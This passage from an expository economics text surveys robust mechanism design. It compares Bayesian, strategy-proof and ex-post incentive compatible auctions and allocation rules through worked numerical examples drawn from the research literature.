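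To state the question, they separate two parts of a participant's private information. The payoff type, θ_i, is the part that affects payoffs. The full type consists of the payoff type and a belief about the others' full types. Since Ben's full type includes his beliefs, Ann's belief about it covers what he thinks of her payoff type, what he thinks she thinks of his, and so on. Her belief about his payoff type alone is her first-order belief. A type space lists the full types each participant might have.

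Most of auction theory uses a small type space, in which each payoff type comes with exactly one belief. Everybody then knows, for example, that if Ann values the painting at $70, she thinks Ben's value is above $50 with probability 60%. At the other extreme, the universal type space contains every payoff type with every coherent set of beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, trace their programme to the economist Robert Wilson's complaint in 1987 that game theorists relied too heavily on assumptions about what everybody knows about everybody else's beliefs. Wilson hoped for "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge", and using a larger type space is the formal way to make them.

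Suppose first that the designer's goal specifies exactly one outcome for each combination of payoff types. Then asking agents about their beliefs doesn't help the designer. Consider a type space in which Ann, whatever her own payoff type, is certain that Ben's is θ_B. If she imitates a type with payoff type θ_A', she expects the outcome that the goal specifies for (θ_A', θ_B), whatever belief she reports. So she reports truthfully only if the ex-post inequality holds at θ_B. Since the designer must be able to achieve the goal in every type space, the inequality must hold at every θ_B.

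Payments complicate the argument, because the designer may not care who pays what and could let payments vary with beliefs. The equivalence still holds if the goal fixes the rest of the outcome and payments are unrestricted. For each θ_B, the designer can take the payments that make Ann report truthfully when she is certain that Ben's payoff type is θ_B, and combine them into one payment rule for Ann. The designer can do the same for Ben, and the two rules don't interfere because neither participant cares what the other pays. Bergemann and Morris call an environment separable if payoff types determine the part of the outcome that everybody cares about and the designer can adjust each participant's private part without affecting anybody else.

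A balanced budget breaks this structure, because whatever Ann pays, Ben must receive. Suppose that Ann and Ben are planning a holiday, and an organiser wants them to travel exactly when Ann is eager to. They can go to the sea or to the mountains, and the organiser doesn't mind which. One will have sunshine and the other rain, and only Ben has seen the forecast. The trip is worth the following amounts, in dollars:

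| | Sunshine | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, if eager | 200 | −100 |
| Ann, if reluctant | −50 | −50 |
| Ben, at the sea | 500 | 500 |
| Ben, in the mountains | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Ben may pay each other, but they can't pay the organiser or receive money from him, and he can't toss coins.

No ex-post incentive compatible mechanism achieves the goal. Let r be what Ben pays Ann if they travel, minus what he pays her if they stay at home. (The payment at home can't depend on his report, since he would report whatever made it smallest.) A reluctant Ann would claim to be eager if r were above $50, so r is at most $50. An eager Ann would need at least $100 to travel into the rain, so the destination has to follow Ben's forecast. Ben prefers the sea by $500 whatever his forecast, so he reports it honestly only if the sea costs him exactly $500 more. Since r is at most $50 for the sea, it is at most −$450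 for the mountains. An eager Ann would then have to pay Ben at least $450 for a mountain trip worth $200 to her, so she would claim to be reluctant.

The problem disappears if the organiser may keep money. He can charge Ben $500 for the sea and nothing for the mountains, and charge Ann nothing. But he can also achieve his goal with a balanced budget if he lets Ann choose among the sea, the mountains and staying at home. If an eager Ann thinks that the sea will have sunshine with probability s, she expects 200s − 100(1 − s) there and 200(1 − s) − 100s in the mountains. The better of the two is worth at least $50 to her, so she travels whatever she believes. A reluctant Ann stays at home, and Ben has nothing to report. This works because the destination depends on Ann's belief about the weather. A direct mechanism in which agents report only their payoff types can't take that belief into account.

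(The ban on coins matters here. If a coin toss chose the destination, an eager Ann would expect $50 whatever the forecast, and the mechanism would be ex-post incentive compatible on average over the toss.)

### A seller who wants revenue

The equivalence also does not cover a seller who wants to earn as much as possible, since she may let both the winner and the price depend on beliefs. Suppose she knows from past auctions how often each combination of values occurs, but not what the bidders believe. This could be a reason to use a strategy-proof auction, which earns her the same average revenue whatever they believe. But Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, point out that it is just as natural to conclude that a seller who knows less about the bidders' beliefs should ask them more about those beliefs.

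Chung and Ely (2007) define two ways in which the best strategy-proof auction could be justified. It has a maxmin foundation if, for every other mechanism, there are beliefs under which that mechanism earns no more than the auction does. It has a Bayesian foundation if there is a single assumption about beliefs under which no other mechanism earns more. The second condition is stronger because the same assumption has to work against every rival mechanism.

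In an example from the 2004 version of the paper, values are private and occur with these probabilities:

| | Ann's value is $4 | Ann's value is $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's value is $11 | 30% | 10% |
| Ben's value is $5 | 30% | 30% |

The best strategy-proof auction offers the painting to Ben for $11 and, if his value is only $5, to Ann for $9. It earns 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × 9 = $7.10 on average.

Chung and Ely then choose beliefs that make this auction hard to beat. When Ann's value is $9, she believes that Ben's value is $11 with probability 25%, which agrees with the table. When her value is $4, she puts this probability at 40%, although the table implies 50%. Ben's beliefs about Ann follow the same pattern.

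The seller could try to exploit Ann's mistake by offering a bet in which she receives $4 if Ben's value is $5 and pays $6 if it is $11. If Ann has the low value, she thinks the bet is fair, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, but the seller gains $1 from her on average. If she has the high value, she also wants the bet, and she correctly expects to gain 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = $1.50. Ann has the low value with probability 0.6, so the seller's average gain is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.

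The seller could instead use a bet to sell to Ann when she values the painting at $4. Normally, a low price for that report would tempt Ann to report $4 when her value is $9. Suppose that if Ann reports $4, she gets the painting and pays $14 when Ben's value is $5, but receives $15 and no painting when his value is $11. If her value is $4, she expects 0.6 × (4 − 14) + 0.4 × 15 = 0, so she is willing to accept. If her value is $9, she expects 0.75 × (9 − 14) + 0.25 × 15 = 0 from reporting $4, so she has no reason to lie. But when Ann's value is $4, the seller loses 50 cents on average, because the seller receives $14 and pays out $15 equally often. The paper puts this loss at $1 or more, which is too high. Chung and Ely prove that no other mechanism beats the strategy-proof auction under these beliefs either.

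Their theorem covers every regular distribution of values. Roughly, a distribution is regular if the seller would never want to give the painting to a bidder at one value and refuse it at a higher one, even if she didn't have to worry about lies. For these distributions, the best strategy-proof auction has both foundations. If the bidders are also alike from the seller's point of view, an ordinary ascending auction with a suitable minimum price is a best strategy-proof auction.

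Ann's 40% in the example doesn't follow from the probabilities in the table, which may seem odd. Chung and Ely show that, for this distribution, no beliefs derived from a common prior would justify the strategy-proof auction. But they argue that a common prior is itself a strong assumption about what bidders know of each other, so a theory meant to do without such assumptions shouldn't require one.

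Outside the regular case, the Bayesian foundation can fail. In their counterexample, Ann's value is $5 or $10 and Ben's is $2 or $4:

| | Ann's value is $5 | Ann's value is $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's value is $4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ben's value is $2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The best strategy-proof auction offers the painting to Ann for $10 and, if she refuses, to Ben for $2. It earns $6 on average. When Ben's value is $4, Ann's is certain to be $5, so the seller would rather sell to her for $5. But if Ben lost the painting by reporting $4 and won it by reporting $2, he would report $2 when his value was $4.

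What the seller can do about this depends on what a Ben with the higher value believes:

- If he wrongly thinks that Ann's value is $10 with probability 1/12 or more, the seller can offer him the painting for certain, at about $2.02 if Ann's value is $5 and $3.82 if it is $10. He accepts, because at present he would lose the painting in the second case. Ann's value is in fact $5, so the seller gets $2.02 instead of $2.
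- If he is sure that Ann's value is $5, the seller can offer him $2 to give up the painting, on condition that he pays $8 if Ann's value turns out to be $10. He accepts, and the seller sells to Ann for $5, which leaves her $3 instead of $2. A Ben whose value is $2 refuses this offer if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that Ann's value is $10.

Similar offers cover the beliefs in between. If a Ben with the lower value also thinks Ann's value is probably $5, the seller can bet against him or, if he tends to be right, sell to Ann for $5. So whatever the seller thinks about the bidders' beliefs, the strategy-proof auction isn't her best choice. The 2004 version leaves open whether a maxmin foundation exists in such cases.

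Tilman Börgers criticised the theorem itself in a 2017 comment whose title begins "(No) Foundations". A maxmin foundation means that no mechanism beats the best strategy-proof auction under all beliefs, but another mechanism may still do at least as well under all beliefs and better under some. According to *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2022), Börgers constructed such a mechanism.

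A side bet shows how this is possible. Suppose that Cleo is also bidding, and that the seller lets Ann and Ben bet $10 on whether Cleo's value is high, for a commission of $1 each. The bet takes place only if both accept, and it doesn't affect the auction. If Ann thinks that Cleo's value is high with probability 70% and Ben thinks 30%, each expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = $3, and the seller earns an extra $2. If they have the same belief, nobody bets and the seller loses nothing, so even a very cautious seller has no reason not to offer the bet.

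A designer can also rely less on beliefs without requiring dominant strategies. Börgers and Li (2018) study a wider class of "strategically simple" mechanisms, in which participants need only first-order beliefs. For example, suppose Ann names a price for her painting and Ben accepts or refuses. Ann has no dominant strategy, since her best price depends on what she thinks the painting is worth to Ben. But she doesn't have to think about what Ben believes, because he should accept any price below his value.

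### Cardinal and ordinal interdependence

Yamashita and Zhu extend Chung and Ely's question to interdependent values, replacing strategy-proof mechanisms with ex-post incentive compatible ones. They find that the answer depends on whether other bidders' information can change the order of a bidder's types.

Interdependence is merely cardinal if Ben's type never changes which of any two Ann types values the painting more. In the auction where the painting is worth θ_A + βθ_B to Ann, Ben's type changes how much she would pay, but for any given type of Ben, an Ann of type 0.8 values the painting more than an Ann of type 0.6, however large β is.

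Interdependence is ordinal if Ben's type can change which of Ann's types values the painting more. Suppose Ann would enjoy the painting on her wall and might also resell it. One type of hers likes it a lot but has no evidence that it is genuine, so she values it at $150 whatever Ben's type is. Another type likes it less but has a document that will prove it genuine if Ben holds a matching one. She values it at $100 without Ben's document and $200 with it. The first type therefore values the painting more than the second if Ben has no matching document, but less if he does. Such reversals are typical when private information has several parts, such as personal taste and evidence about resale value.

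If interdependence is only cardinal and a regularity condition holds, Yamashita and Zhu prove that the best ex-post incentive compatible mechanism has both foundations. The proof follows Chung and Ely's. The result can fail with ordinal interdependence, as an example from the 2018 working paper shows. A seller has two copies of a print, one for Ann and one for Ben. Each buyer has a payoff type of 1 or 2. Ann values her copy at $2 if the types match and at $1 if they don't, so Ben's type determines which of her types values it more. Ben values his copy at $2 if his type is 1 and at $3 if it is 2. The types are independent. Ben's is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and Ann's is 2 with probability 2/3.

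The best ex-post incentive compatible mechanism charges Ben $2. If Ben's type is 1, it charges Ann $1, and she buys whether her type is 1 or 2. If Ben's type is 2, it charges her $2, and she buys only if her type is 2. When Ann's type is 1, she therefore gains $1 if Ben's type is 1 and nothing otherwise.

The seller can charge this Ann more. If Ann claimed to be type 2 instead, she would also have to buy when Ben's type is 2, paying $2 for a print worth $1 to her. The threat of this loss gives the seller room to raise what type 1 pays, by an amount that depends on what she believes about Ben. Yamashita and Zhu let an Ann of type 1 report the probability y that Ben's type is 1, and set her payments as follows, where R is the square root of y² + (1 − y)²:

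- If Ben's type is 1, she gets the print and pays 2 − y/R.
- If Ben's type is 2, she gets nothing and pays 1 − (1 − y)/R.

If y is 0.5, she pays about $1.29 in the first case and $0.29 in the second, and expects to gain about $0.21. She would expect to gain nothing by claiming to be type 2 or by staying away. For any y, under the formula she expects to gain the most by reporting y honestly, and an Ann of type 2 has no reason to imitate her. Unless y is 0 or 1, meaning she is certain of Ben's type, she pays more than before in both cases, so the seller earns more.

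If Ann is certain of Ben's type and right, these payments equal the old ones. But the seller can then use Ann's report to charge Ben more. If Ann reports that she is type 1 and that Ben is certainly type 2, the seller raises Ben's price from $2 to $3 and fines Ann more than $3 if she is wrong. The modified mechanism earns more than the best ex-post incentive compatible one under all beliefs, including those held with certainty.

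When there are finitely many payoff types and no bidder is ever certain of the others' types, Yamashita and Zhu prove that, under some further conditions, the best ex-post incentive compatible mechanism has a foundation if and only if interdependence isn't ordinal. If bidders may be certain, Yamashita and Zhu need stronger conditions, including that the seller can change what one bidder gets without changing what the others get. This is possible when selling two copies of a good but not when selling only one. With a continuum of payoff types, they show only by example that a seller can similarly improve on the best ex-post incentive compatible mechanism.

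How strongly these results count against ex-post incentive compatibility depends on what a cautious seller wants. In the prints example, her extra revenue is positive under all beliefs but shrinks towards zero as Ann becomes nearly certain and is right. Her guaranteed revenue is therefore the same with both mechanisms. Chung and Ely's formal definition compares only guaranteed revenue, so under it the new mechanism doesn't refute the maxmin foundation. Yamashita and Zhu instead follow Chung and Ely's verbal definition, under which a mechanism refutes the foundation if it always earns more, by however little.

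## What each requirement costs the designer

A seller who knows what the bidders believe can use any Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism. If she insists on strategy-proofness or ex-post incentive compatibility, she has fewer mechanisms to choose from, so she can't earn more and may earn less. The size of any loss depends mainly on the structure of the bidders' types.

### Types that are private, independent and one-dimensional

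In the first-price auction with values between 0 and 1, Ann expects to gain 0.32 when her value is 0.8. In a second-price auction, she would also win whenever Ben's value is below 0.8 and would pay 0.4 on average when she wins, so her expected gain would again be 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The two auctions give her the same expected gain at every value and give the seller the same average revenue. Her payments differ only at particular type profiles. If Ben's value is 0.2, Ann pays 0.4 in the first-price auction and 0.2 in the second-price one.

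Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, prove that if values are private and independent, a seller of one object can replace any Bayesian mechanism with a strategy-proof one that gives each bidder, at each value, the same chance of winning and the same average payment. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extend the result to other collective decisions, such as public projects. They assume that types are private, independent and described by a single number, and that the payoff from each outcome rises linearly with that number. The strategy-proof mechanism then gives each participant, at each type, the same expected payoff as the original mechanism, and produces the same expected total surplus.

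An example shows how the proof works. Suppose Ann and Ben each value the painting at $40 or $80, independently and with equal probability. If their values match, the seller tosses a coin for the painting. If they differ, each gets it with probability 1/4, and otherwise the seller keeps it. Ann's chances are as follows:

| | Ben's value is $40 | Ben's value is $80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value is $40 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
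| Ann's value is $80 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If the seller charges each bidder $15 whatever they report, truthful reporting is optimal on average. But no payments make this rule strategy-proof. When Ben reports $40, Ann lowers her chance of winning by 25 percentage points if she reports $80 instead of $40. That costs her $10 if her value is $40 and $20 if it is $80. The seller would have to reduce her payment for reporting $80 by at most $10, so that she doesn't overreport when her value is $40, and by at least $20, so that she doesn't underreport when it is $80.

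If we replace every entry in the table with 3/8, the averages stay the same, Ann's report no longer affects anything, and the $15 payment still works.

In general, Gershkov and colleagues look at all rules that have the same averages as the original and the same overall probability of each outcome, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose that under this rule Ann's chance against one type of Ben still fell as her type rose. Her average chance doesn't fall, so her chance must rise against another type of Ben. The designer could then move the two unequal chances slightly closer together in both places. This would keep the averages the same and reduce the sum of squares, which is impossible because the sum was already the smallest. So the chosen rule never lowers Ann's chance as her type rises, and suitable payments make it strategy-proof. The method builds on a 1991 theorem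 by Gutmann and others.

If everyone was willing to take part in the original mechanism based on their average payoff across the others' possible types, everyone is also willing to take part in the new one whatever the others' types are.

However, the outcome at a given type profile can change a great deal, which matters if the designer cares about more than average payoffs. Suppose two firms compete for a licence to use an innovation, and each firm's cost saving is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A regulator licenses the firm with the larger saving, but refuses both if the savings differ by more than 0.5, because the winner might drive its rival out of the market. In the strategy-proof equivalent, each firm gets the licence with probability equal to its own saving, capped at 0.5. If the savings are 0.9 and 0.2, the original rule licenses neither firm, but the equivalent licenses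 the stronger firm with probability 0.5, which is what the regulator wanted to prevent.

The designer may not even be able to keep the average chance of each outcome for each type. Gershkov and colleagues show this with two neighbours who may get a tunnel or a bridge. In one version, each neighbour's type is low or high with equal probability, and both neighbours like the tunnel and the bridge equally. A low type has a 5% chance of a tunnel and a 25% chance of a bridge, while a high type has chances of 35% and 5%. Something is built 30% of the time for a low type and 40% for a high type, so truthful reporting can be optimal on average.

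Suppose a strategy-proof rule kept these numbers. When the first neighbour is low, the chance of building must be at least as high if the second is high as if the second is low. That chance averages 30%, so it must be at least 30% when the second is high. But in that case the chance of a tunnel is at most 10%, because it averages 5% for the low type, and the chance of a bridge is at most 10%, because it averages 5% for the high type. The chance of building is then at most 20%, so no strategy-proof rule can keep these numbers.

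### Two units for sale

The equivalence can fail when a type is more than one number. In another example from Gershkov and colleagues, a seller must sell two identical prints to Ann and Ben. Each bidder's type is (1,1), (2,1) or (5,3), with equal probability. The first number is the value of one print and the second is the extra value of the other, so a bidder of type (5,3) would pay up to 8 for both. The seller's highest revenue is 191/45 (about 4.244) with a Bayesian mechanism and 38/9 (about 4.222) with a strategy-proof one.

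In the best strategy-proof mechanism, if neither bidder is of type (5,3), a coin toss decides who gets both prints, and the winner pays 2. A bidder of type (5,3) who faces a lower type gets both prints and pays 5. If both bidders are of type (5,3), each gets one print and pays 5. The seller earns a total of 8 + 20 + 10 = 38 over the nine equally likely type profiles.

Virtual values help explain how a Bayesian mechanism can earn more. A type's virtual value is what the seller gains from selling to it, after allowing for the temptation of higher types to imitate it. For (1,1), it is −1 for the first print and 1 for the second. For (2,1), it is −1 for both, because selling a second print to this type makes it more attractive for (5,3) to imitate. So the seller would rather sell both prints to a (1,1) bidder than to a (2,1) bidder.

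The best Bayesian mechanism leans this way, giving (1,1) both prints 55% of the time when the two types meet. In return, a (2,1) bidder who meets another (2,1) bidder gets one print for certain. The mechanism is not strategy-proof. Against a rival of type (1,1), reporting (2,1) instead of (1,1) lowers a bidder's chance of both prints from 50% to 45%. This reduces the expected value of the prints by 0.1 for a bidder of type (1,1) and by 0.15 for one of type (2,1), so the same problem arises as in the table above. Payments can solve it on average over the rival's types.

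The example doesn't depend on types having two parts. Gershkov and colleagues reproduce its payoffs with a type that is a single number, 1, 2 or 5, if the value of two prints rises nonlinearly with that number.

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Häfner and colleagues show that the seller can earn the full 191/45 in a game in which only one bidder acts at a time. She asks Ann whether she claims to be (5,3), and then asks Ben the same. Anyone who said no is then asked, in the same order, whether they claim to be (2,1). The outcomes and average payments are:

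| | Ben claims neither | Ben claims (2,1) | Ben claims (5,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann claims neither | Coin toss for both prints; each pays 1 | Coin toss for both prints; each pays 1 | Ben gets both and pays 8 |
| Ann claims (2,1) | Ann gets both with probability 40%, Ben with 60%; they pay 0.2 and 1.2 | One print each; Ann pays 2, Ben 1.4 | Ben gets both and pays 1.4 |
| Ann claims (5,3) | Ann gets both and pays 2 | Ann gets both and pays 8 | One print each; each pays 5 |

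The payments in the nine cells total 38.2, an average of 191/45. Suppose Ann's type is (5,3). If she reports it truthfully, she gains 6 when Ben's type is (1,1) and nothing otherwise. If she denies it and later claims neither, she gains 3 against either of Ben's lower types. Both plans give her 2 on average, so she is willing to be truthful. If she knew that Ben's type was (2,1), she would rather lie, so the mechanism isn't ex-post incentive compatible. But it is leakage-proof, like the Dutch auction that makes one offer at a time.

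Here strategy-proofness reduces the seller's revenue, but leakage-proofness does not. Häfner and colleagues call this result fragile. It can fail with four types, three bidders or three units.

### Correlated types

When types are correlated, the seller can make a bet with one bidder that depends on another's report. Suppose Ann and Ben each value the painting at $40 or $100 with equal probability, and their values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction, Ann gains $60 when her value is $100 and Ben's is $40, so her expected gain is $12 if her value is $100 and zero if it is $40.

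The seller can now add a side payment that depends only on Ben's report. Ann pays $16 if Ben reports $100 and receives $4 if he reports $40. If her value is $40, she expects to pay 0.2 × 16 − 0.8 × 4 = $0. If her value is $100, she expects to pay 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 4 = $12, her entire expected gain. If Ben faces the same terms, the seller's average revenue rises from $64 to $76, the painting's average value to whoever values it most. The mechanism is still strategy-proof, because neither bidder can influence their own side payment.

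This method comes from Crémer and McLean, who, according to McLean and Postlewaite, used it in their 1985 auctions for bidders with interdependent values. It requires full rank, meaning that no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted combination of other types' beliefs. Without full rank, the Bayesian condition can allow the seller to extract more.

Suppose Ann is the only buyer. Ben doesn't want the painting, but his view of the art market is correlated with what the painting is worth to Ann.

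| Ann's value | Ben thinks the market is rising | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| $20 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| $30 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| $40 | 40% | 30% | 30% |

To extract everything, the seller must always sell to Ann. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the price can then depend only on Ben's report. The $10 and $30 rows have the same average as the $20 and $40 rows, so any such price has the same average for both pairs of types. But taking Ann's whole value would require an average price of $20 for the first pair and $30 for the second, which is impossible.

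A Bayesian mechanism can offer a different bet for each report. If Ann reports $10, she gets the painting and receives $95 if Ben says "rising", but pays $55 if he says "flat" and $205 if he says "falling". If the painting is worth $10 to her, she expects to pay exactly $10. At any other value she would expect to pay at least $40 for the same report, so she gains nothing by making it. Similar bets exist for the other three values. Gershkov and colleagues cite an example from Crémer and McLean's 1988 paper in which a Bayesian mechanism extracts the bidders' entire surplus and no strategy-proof mechanism can.

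Both kinds of extraction depend on the seller knowing exactly what the bidders believe. In the first example, if Ann's value is $40 and she thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben's is $100, instead of 20%, she expects to lose $2 from the side payment and stays away. The side payments also become very large as the correlation weakens. If Ann's and Ben's values match only 51% of the time, she must pay about $750 when Ben reports $100 and receive about $720 when he reports $40. With a strategy-proof mechanism, the seller can predict what participating bidders will report without knowing their beliefs, but she can't predict whether they will take part. If participation must also be worthwhile at every type profile, the seller can't use these side payments, since a losing bidder would sometimes owe money.

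### Interdependent values with one signal each

When values are interdependent, the comparison is between Bayesian and ex-post incentive compatibility, since ex post strategy-proofness is usually too strong a requirement. Sometimes the designer loses nothing by imposing the ex-post condition. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, consider an object whose value to every bidder is the highest of all the bidders' signals, as when the winner can use the best idea anyone has had for it. If the seller must sell, the best Bayesian mechanism sells to a random bidder at a fixed price that everybody accepts.

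When Ann's and Ben's signals are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that price is 0.5, the average value to a bidder whose own signal is 0. The seller can instead toss a coin to choose the winner and charge them the other bidder's signal. The seller still earns 0.5 on average, and the winner never overpays. Neither bidder's report affects their own price or chance of winning, so the mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible.

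In an example that Gershkov and colleagues adapt from Maskin, the condition does leave the designer worse off. Ann's and Ben's signals are each 1 or 10 with equal probability, and bidder i values the object at x_i + 2x_j. Single-crossing fails because a bidder's signal affects the rival's value more than the bidder's own. When the signals differ, the object should go to the bidder with the lower signal, who values it at 21, while the other values it at 12. But then a higher signal would make a bidder less likely to win, which neither condition allows.

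The best ex-post incentive compatible mechanism tosses a coin, for an average total value of 16.5. A Bayesian mechanism can reach 16.875. When the signals differ, it gives the object to the bidder with the lower signal three quarters of the time. When both are 10 it tosses a coin, and when both are 1 it keeps the object. Each bidder then has a 3/8 chance of winning whatever they report, so truthful reporting is optimal on average. Keeping the object when both signals are 1 loses a value of only 3, and it allows a better allocation in the two cases where the signals differ.

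### Signals with several parts

Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that the ex-post condition can be very restrictive when values are interdependent and signals are continuous and multidimensional. For generic valuations, meaning almost all of them, the only deterministic rules that are ex-post incentive compatible choose the same outcome whatever people report, even if the designer can use any payments.

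The earlier painting, worth p_A + c_A × c_B to Ann and p_B + c_A × c_B to Ben, shows why. Suppose the seller must give it to one of them. Ann's price can depend only on Ben's signals, and she must win exactly when the painting is worth more to her than that price. The same goes for Ben. When the painting is worth exactly Ann's price to her, a tiny change in her signals would make Ben the winner, so it must also be worth exactly Ben's price to him.

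Now raise c_A by a small amount d and lower p_A by c_B × d. Ann's value doesn't change, so she is still at her price and Ben must still be at his. But the painting is now worth c_B × d more to him, so his price must have risen by that amount. If his price rises by a for each unit of c_A and by b for each unit of p_A, then

a − b × c_B = c_B.

Ben's price can't depend on c_B, and types of Ben with many different values of c_B may be at their price against the same Ann. The equation holds for all of them only if a = 0 and b = −1. So a rise in p_A must lower Ben's price, which makes him win. But it also makes the painting more valuable to Ann, so she should win as well. The designer can avoid this contradiction only by having no such boundary and giving the painting to the same person every time.

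In the general proof, the corresponding requirement is that certain rates at which one part of a signal substitutes for another must be the same for all participants. One-dimensional signals meet this requirement automatically because they have only one part, but with several dimensions it becomes a system of differential equations that most valuations don't satisfy.

Suitable prices exist for some special valuations. Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether to build a road that is worth p_A + c_A × c_B to her and p_B + c_A × c_B to him. They can build it whenever p_A + p_B + c_A × c_B exceeds a fixed number k, and charge Ann k − p_B and Ben k − p_A. Each then wants the road exactly when it is built. But if the road is instead worth p_B + c_A² × c_B to Ben, the same calculation as before gives a = 0 and b = −2c_A. His price would have to stay the same as c_A changes, yet fall with p_A at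 a rate that depends on c_A. This is impossible, because if the price doesn't depend on c_A, neither does the rate at which it changes with p_A.

### Ways around the impossibility

The theorem assumes that for any two outcomes, at least two people care which one happens. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that selling an ordinary object violates this assumption if the seller may keep it. Only Ann cares whether she gets the painting or the seller keeps it. The seller can therefore separate the cases where Ann wins from those where Ben wins by keeping the painting in the cases between them.

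In Bikhchandani's mechanism, the seller fixes Ben's signals and groups Ann's signals by the value they give her. For each group, the seller finds the highest value Ben could have at any signal in it. Ann's price is her value in the group where the two values are equal. In the painting example, Ann's price is p_B + c_B, which is what the painting would be worth to Ben if c_A were 1. Ben's price is p_A + c_A.

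Suppose Ann's signals are p = 0.8 and c = 0.5 and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.4. The painting is worth 1.0 to Ann, and she gets it for 0.6. If her p is only 0.3, the painting is worth 0.5 to her and 0.4 to Ben. Her price is still 0.6 and his is 0.8, so the seller keeps it.

Whenever this mechanism sells the painting, the buyer is the person who values it most. But if all four signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the seller keeps the painting 39% of the time. The average value created is about 0.60, compared with 0.75 if the seller always gave the painting to Ann. Bikhchandani notes that the mechanism need not be the most efficient one available. The example shows that an ex-post incentive compatible rule can respond to reports, but a designer who cares about total value would do better to ignore the reports than to use this mechanism.

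It also matters that types are continuous. Suppose p can be only 0 or 1, while c can be 0 or 0.5. The seller can now always sell the painting to the bidder with the higher p, with ties going to Ann. When Ben's p is 1, Ann must win if her p is 1 and lose if it is 0. The painting is worth at least 1 to her if her p is 1 and at most 0.25 if it is 0, so a price of 0.5 works. Ben's price when Ann's p is 0 can also be 0.5. These prices work because the gap between types is large enough. If p came in steps of 0.1, the common part of the value could outweigh a step, and this rule would no longer work.

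McLean and Postlewaite relax the condition itself. They call a mechanism weakly ε-ex post incentive compatible if, whatever a participant's type, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that truth is still the best report once the others' types are known. A participant's expected gain from spying on the others' types is then at most ε times the largest possible gain, so spying isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. They show that an efficient mechanism of this kind exists if each participant is "informationally small", meaning that one person's information would hardly change what everybody else's information already implies, as with one more survey of an oil field that fifty companies have already surveyed. The mechanism pays participants small rewards for honesty, and in one model the total of these rewards goes to zero as the number of participants grows.

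### When only constant rules qualify

Finite type sets don't always help the designer, especially without payments. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between two outcomes, x and z, and each has type 0 or 1. Ann prefers x if the types match and z if they differ. Ben's preferences are the reverse.

Suppose a rule chooses x when both types are 0. Ben would rather have z, so the rule must also choose x if he reports 1, or he would lie. When Ann's type is 0 and Ben's is 1, Ann would rather have z, so the rule must also choose x if she reports 1. When both types are 1, Ben again prefers z, so the rule must choose x if he reports 0. It therefore always chooses x. The same argument in the other direction shows that a rule that chooses z when both types are 0 always chooses z.

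If the two types are independent and equally likely, a rule that chooses x exactly when Ann reports 0 is Bayesian incentive compatible. Ann has no reason to lie because she doesn't know whether she wants x or z, and Ben has none because his report doesn't affect the outcome.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models*. They show that only constant mechanisms are ex-post incentive compatible in environments that are both strict and "knit". An environment is strict if nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes. Roughly, it is knit if chains of one-person changes like the one above connect all type profiles and outcomes. In partially knit environments, other mechanisms may be ex-post incentive compatible, and those that are also resist lies by groups, which ex-post incentive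 compatibility doesn't ensure in general.

### Trade between a buyer and a seller

A designer who wants participants never to regret their reports often also wants them never to regret taking part, and requiring both can severely limit what the designer can achieve. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) studies a sale between two people in which the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. In one example, only the seller knows the item's quality x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The item is worth x + 0.01 to the seller and 4x to the buyer, so they should trade unless the quality is almost zero.

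The only mechanism that satisfies both ex-post incentive compatibility and ex-post individual rationality is one in which the buyer and seller never trade. At quality 0, the item is worth nothing to the buyer and 0.01 to the seller, so no price is acceptable to both. If they traded at quality 0.5, the price would have to be at least 0.51. A seller with an item of quality 0 would then claim that its quality was 0.5.

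If taking part only has to be worthwhile on average, a fixed price of 1.01 works. The seller always accepts, and the buyer gets an item worth 2 on average, compared with 0.51 if the seller keeps it. The buyer will sometimes regret the purchase, for example when the quality is 0.1 and the item is worth 0.4. The sale is still ex-post incentive compatible, because the price and the trade don't depend on anybody's report. In this example, the loss comes from requiring that nobody ever regret taking part, and ex-post incentive compatibility causes no loss on its own.

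### Giving away goods of uncertain quality

In *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026), the ex-post incentive condition alone hurts the designer, even though taking part only has to be worthwhile on average. The designer wants to give a good, such as a vaccine or a donated organ, to as many people as possible and can't use payments. The good is worth 1 to everyone if its quality is high and −1 if it is low, and the two are equally likely. Each person has private evidence about the quality, summarized by a belief s that it is high.

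Suppose there are two people, Ann and Ben, and s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their combined evidence favours high quality exactly when their beliefs add up to more than 1. The efficient rule gives each of them the good in that case and not otherwise.

Among ex-post incentive compatible rules, the efficient rule is the best the designer can do. Given Ben's report, all types of Ann for whom the combined evidence is unfavourable must have the same chance of getting the good, because otherwise they would all make whichever report gave the lowest chance. One of those types is nearly certain that the quality is low and won't accept any positive chance, so the chance must be zero for all of them.

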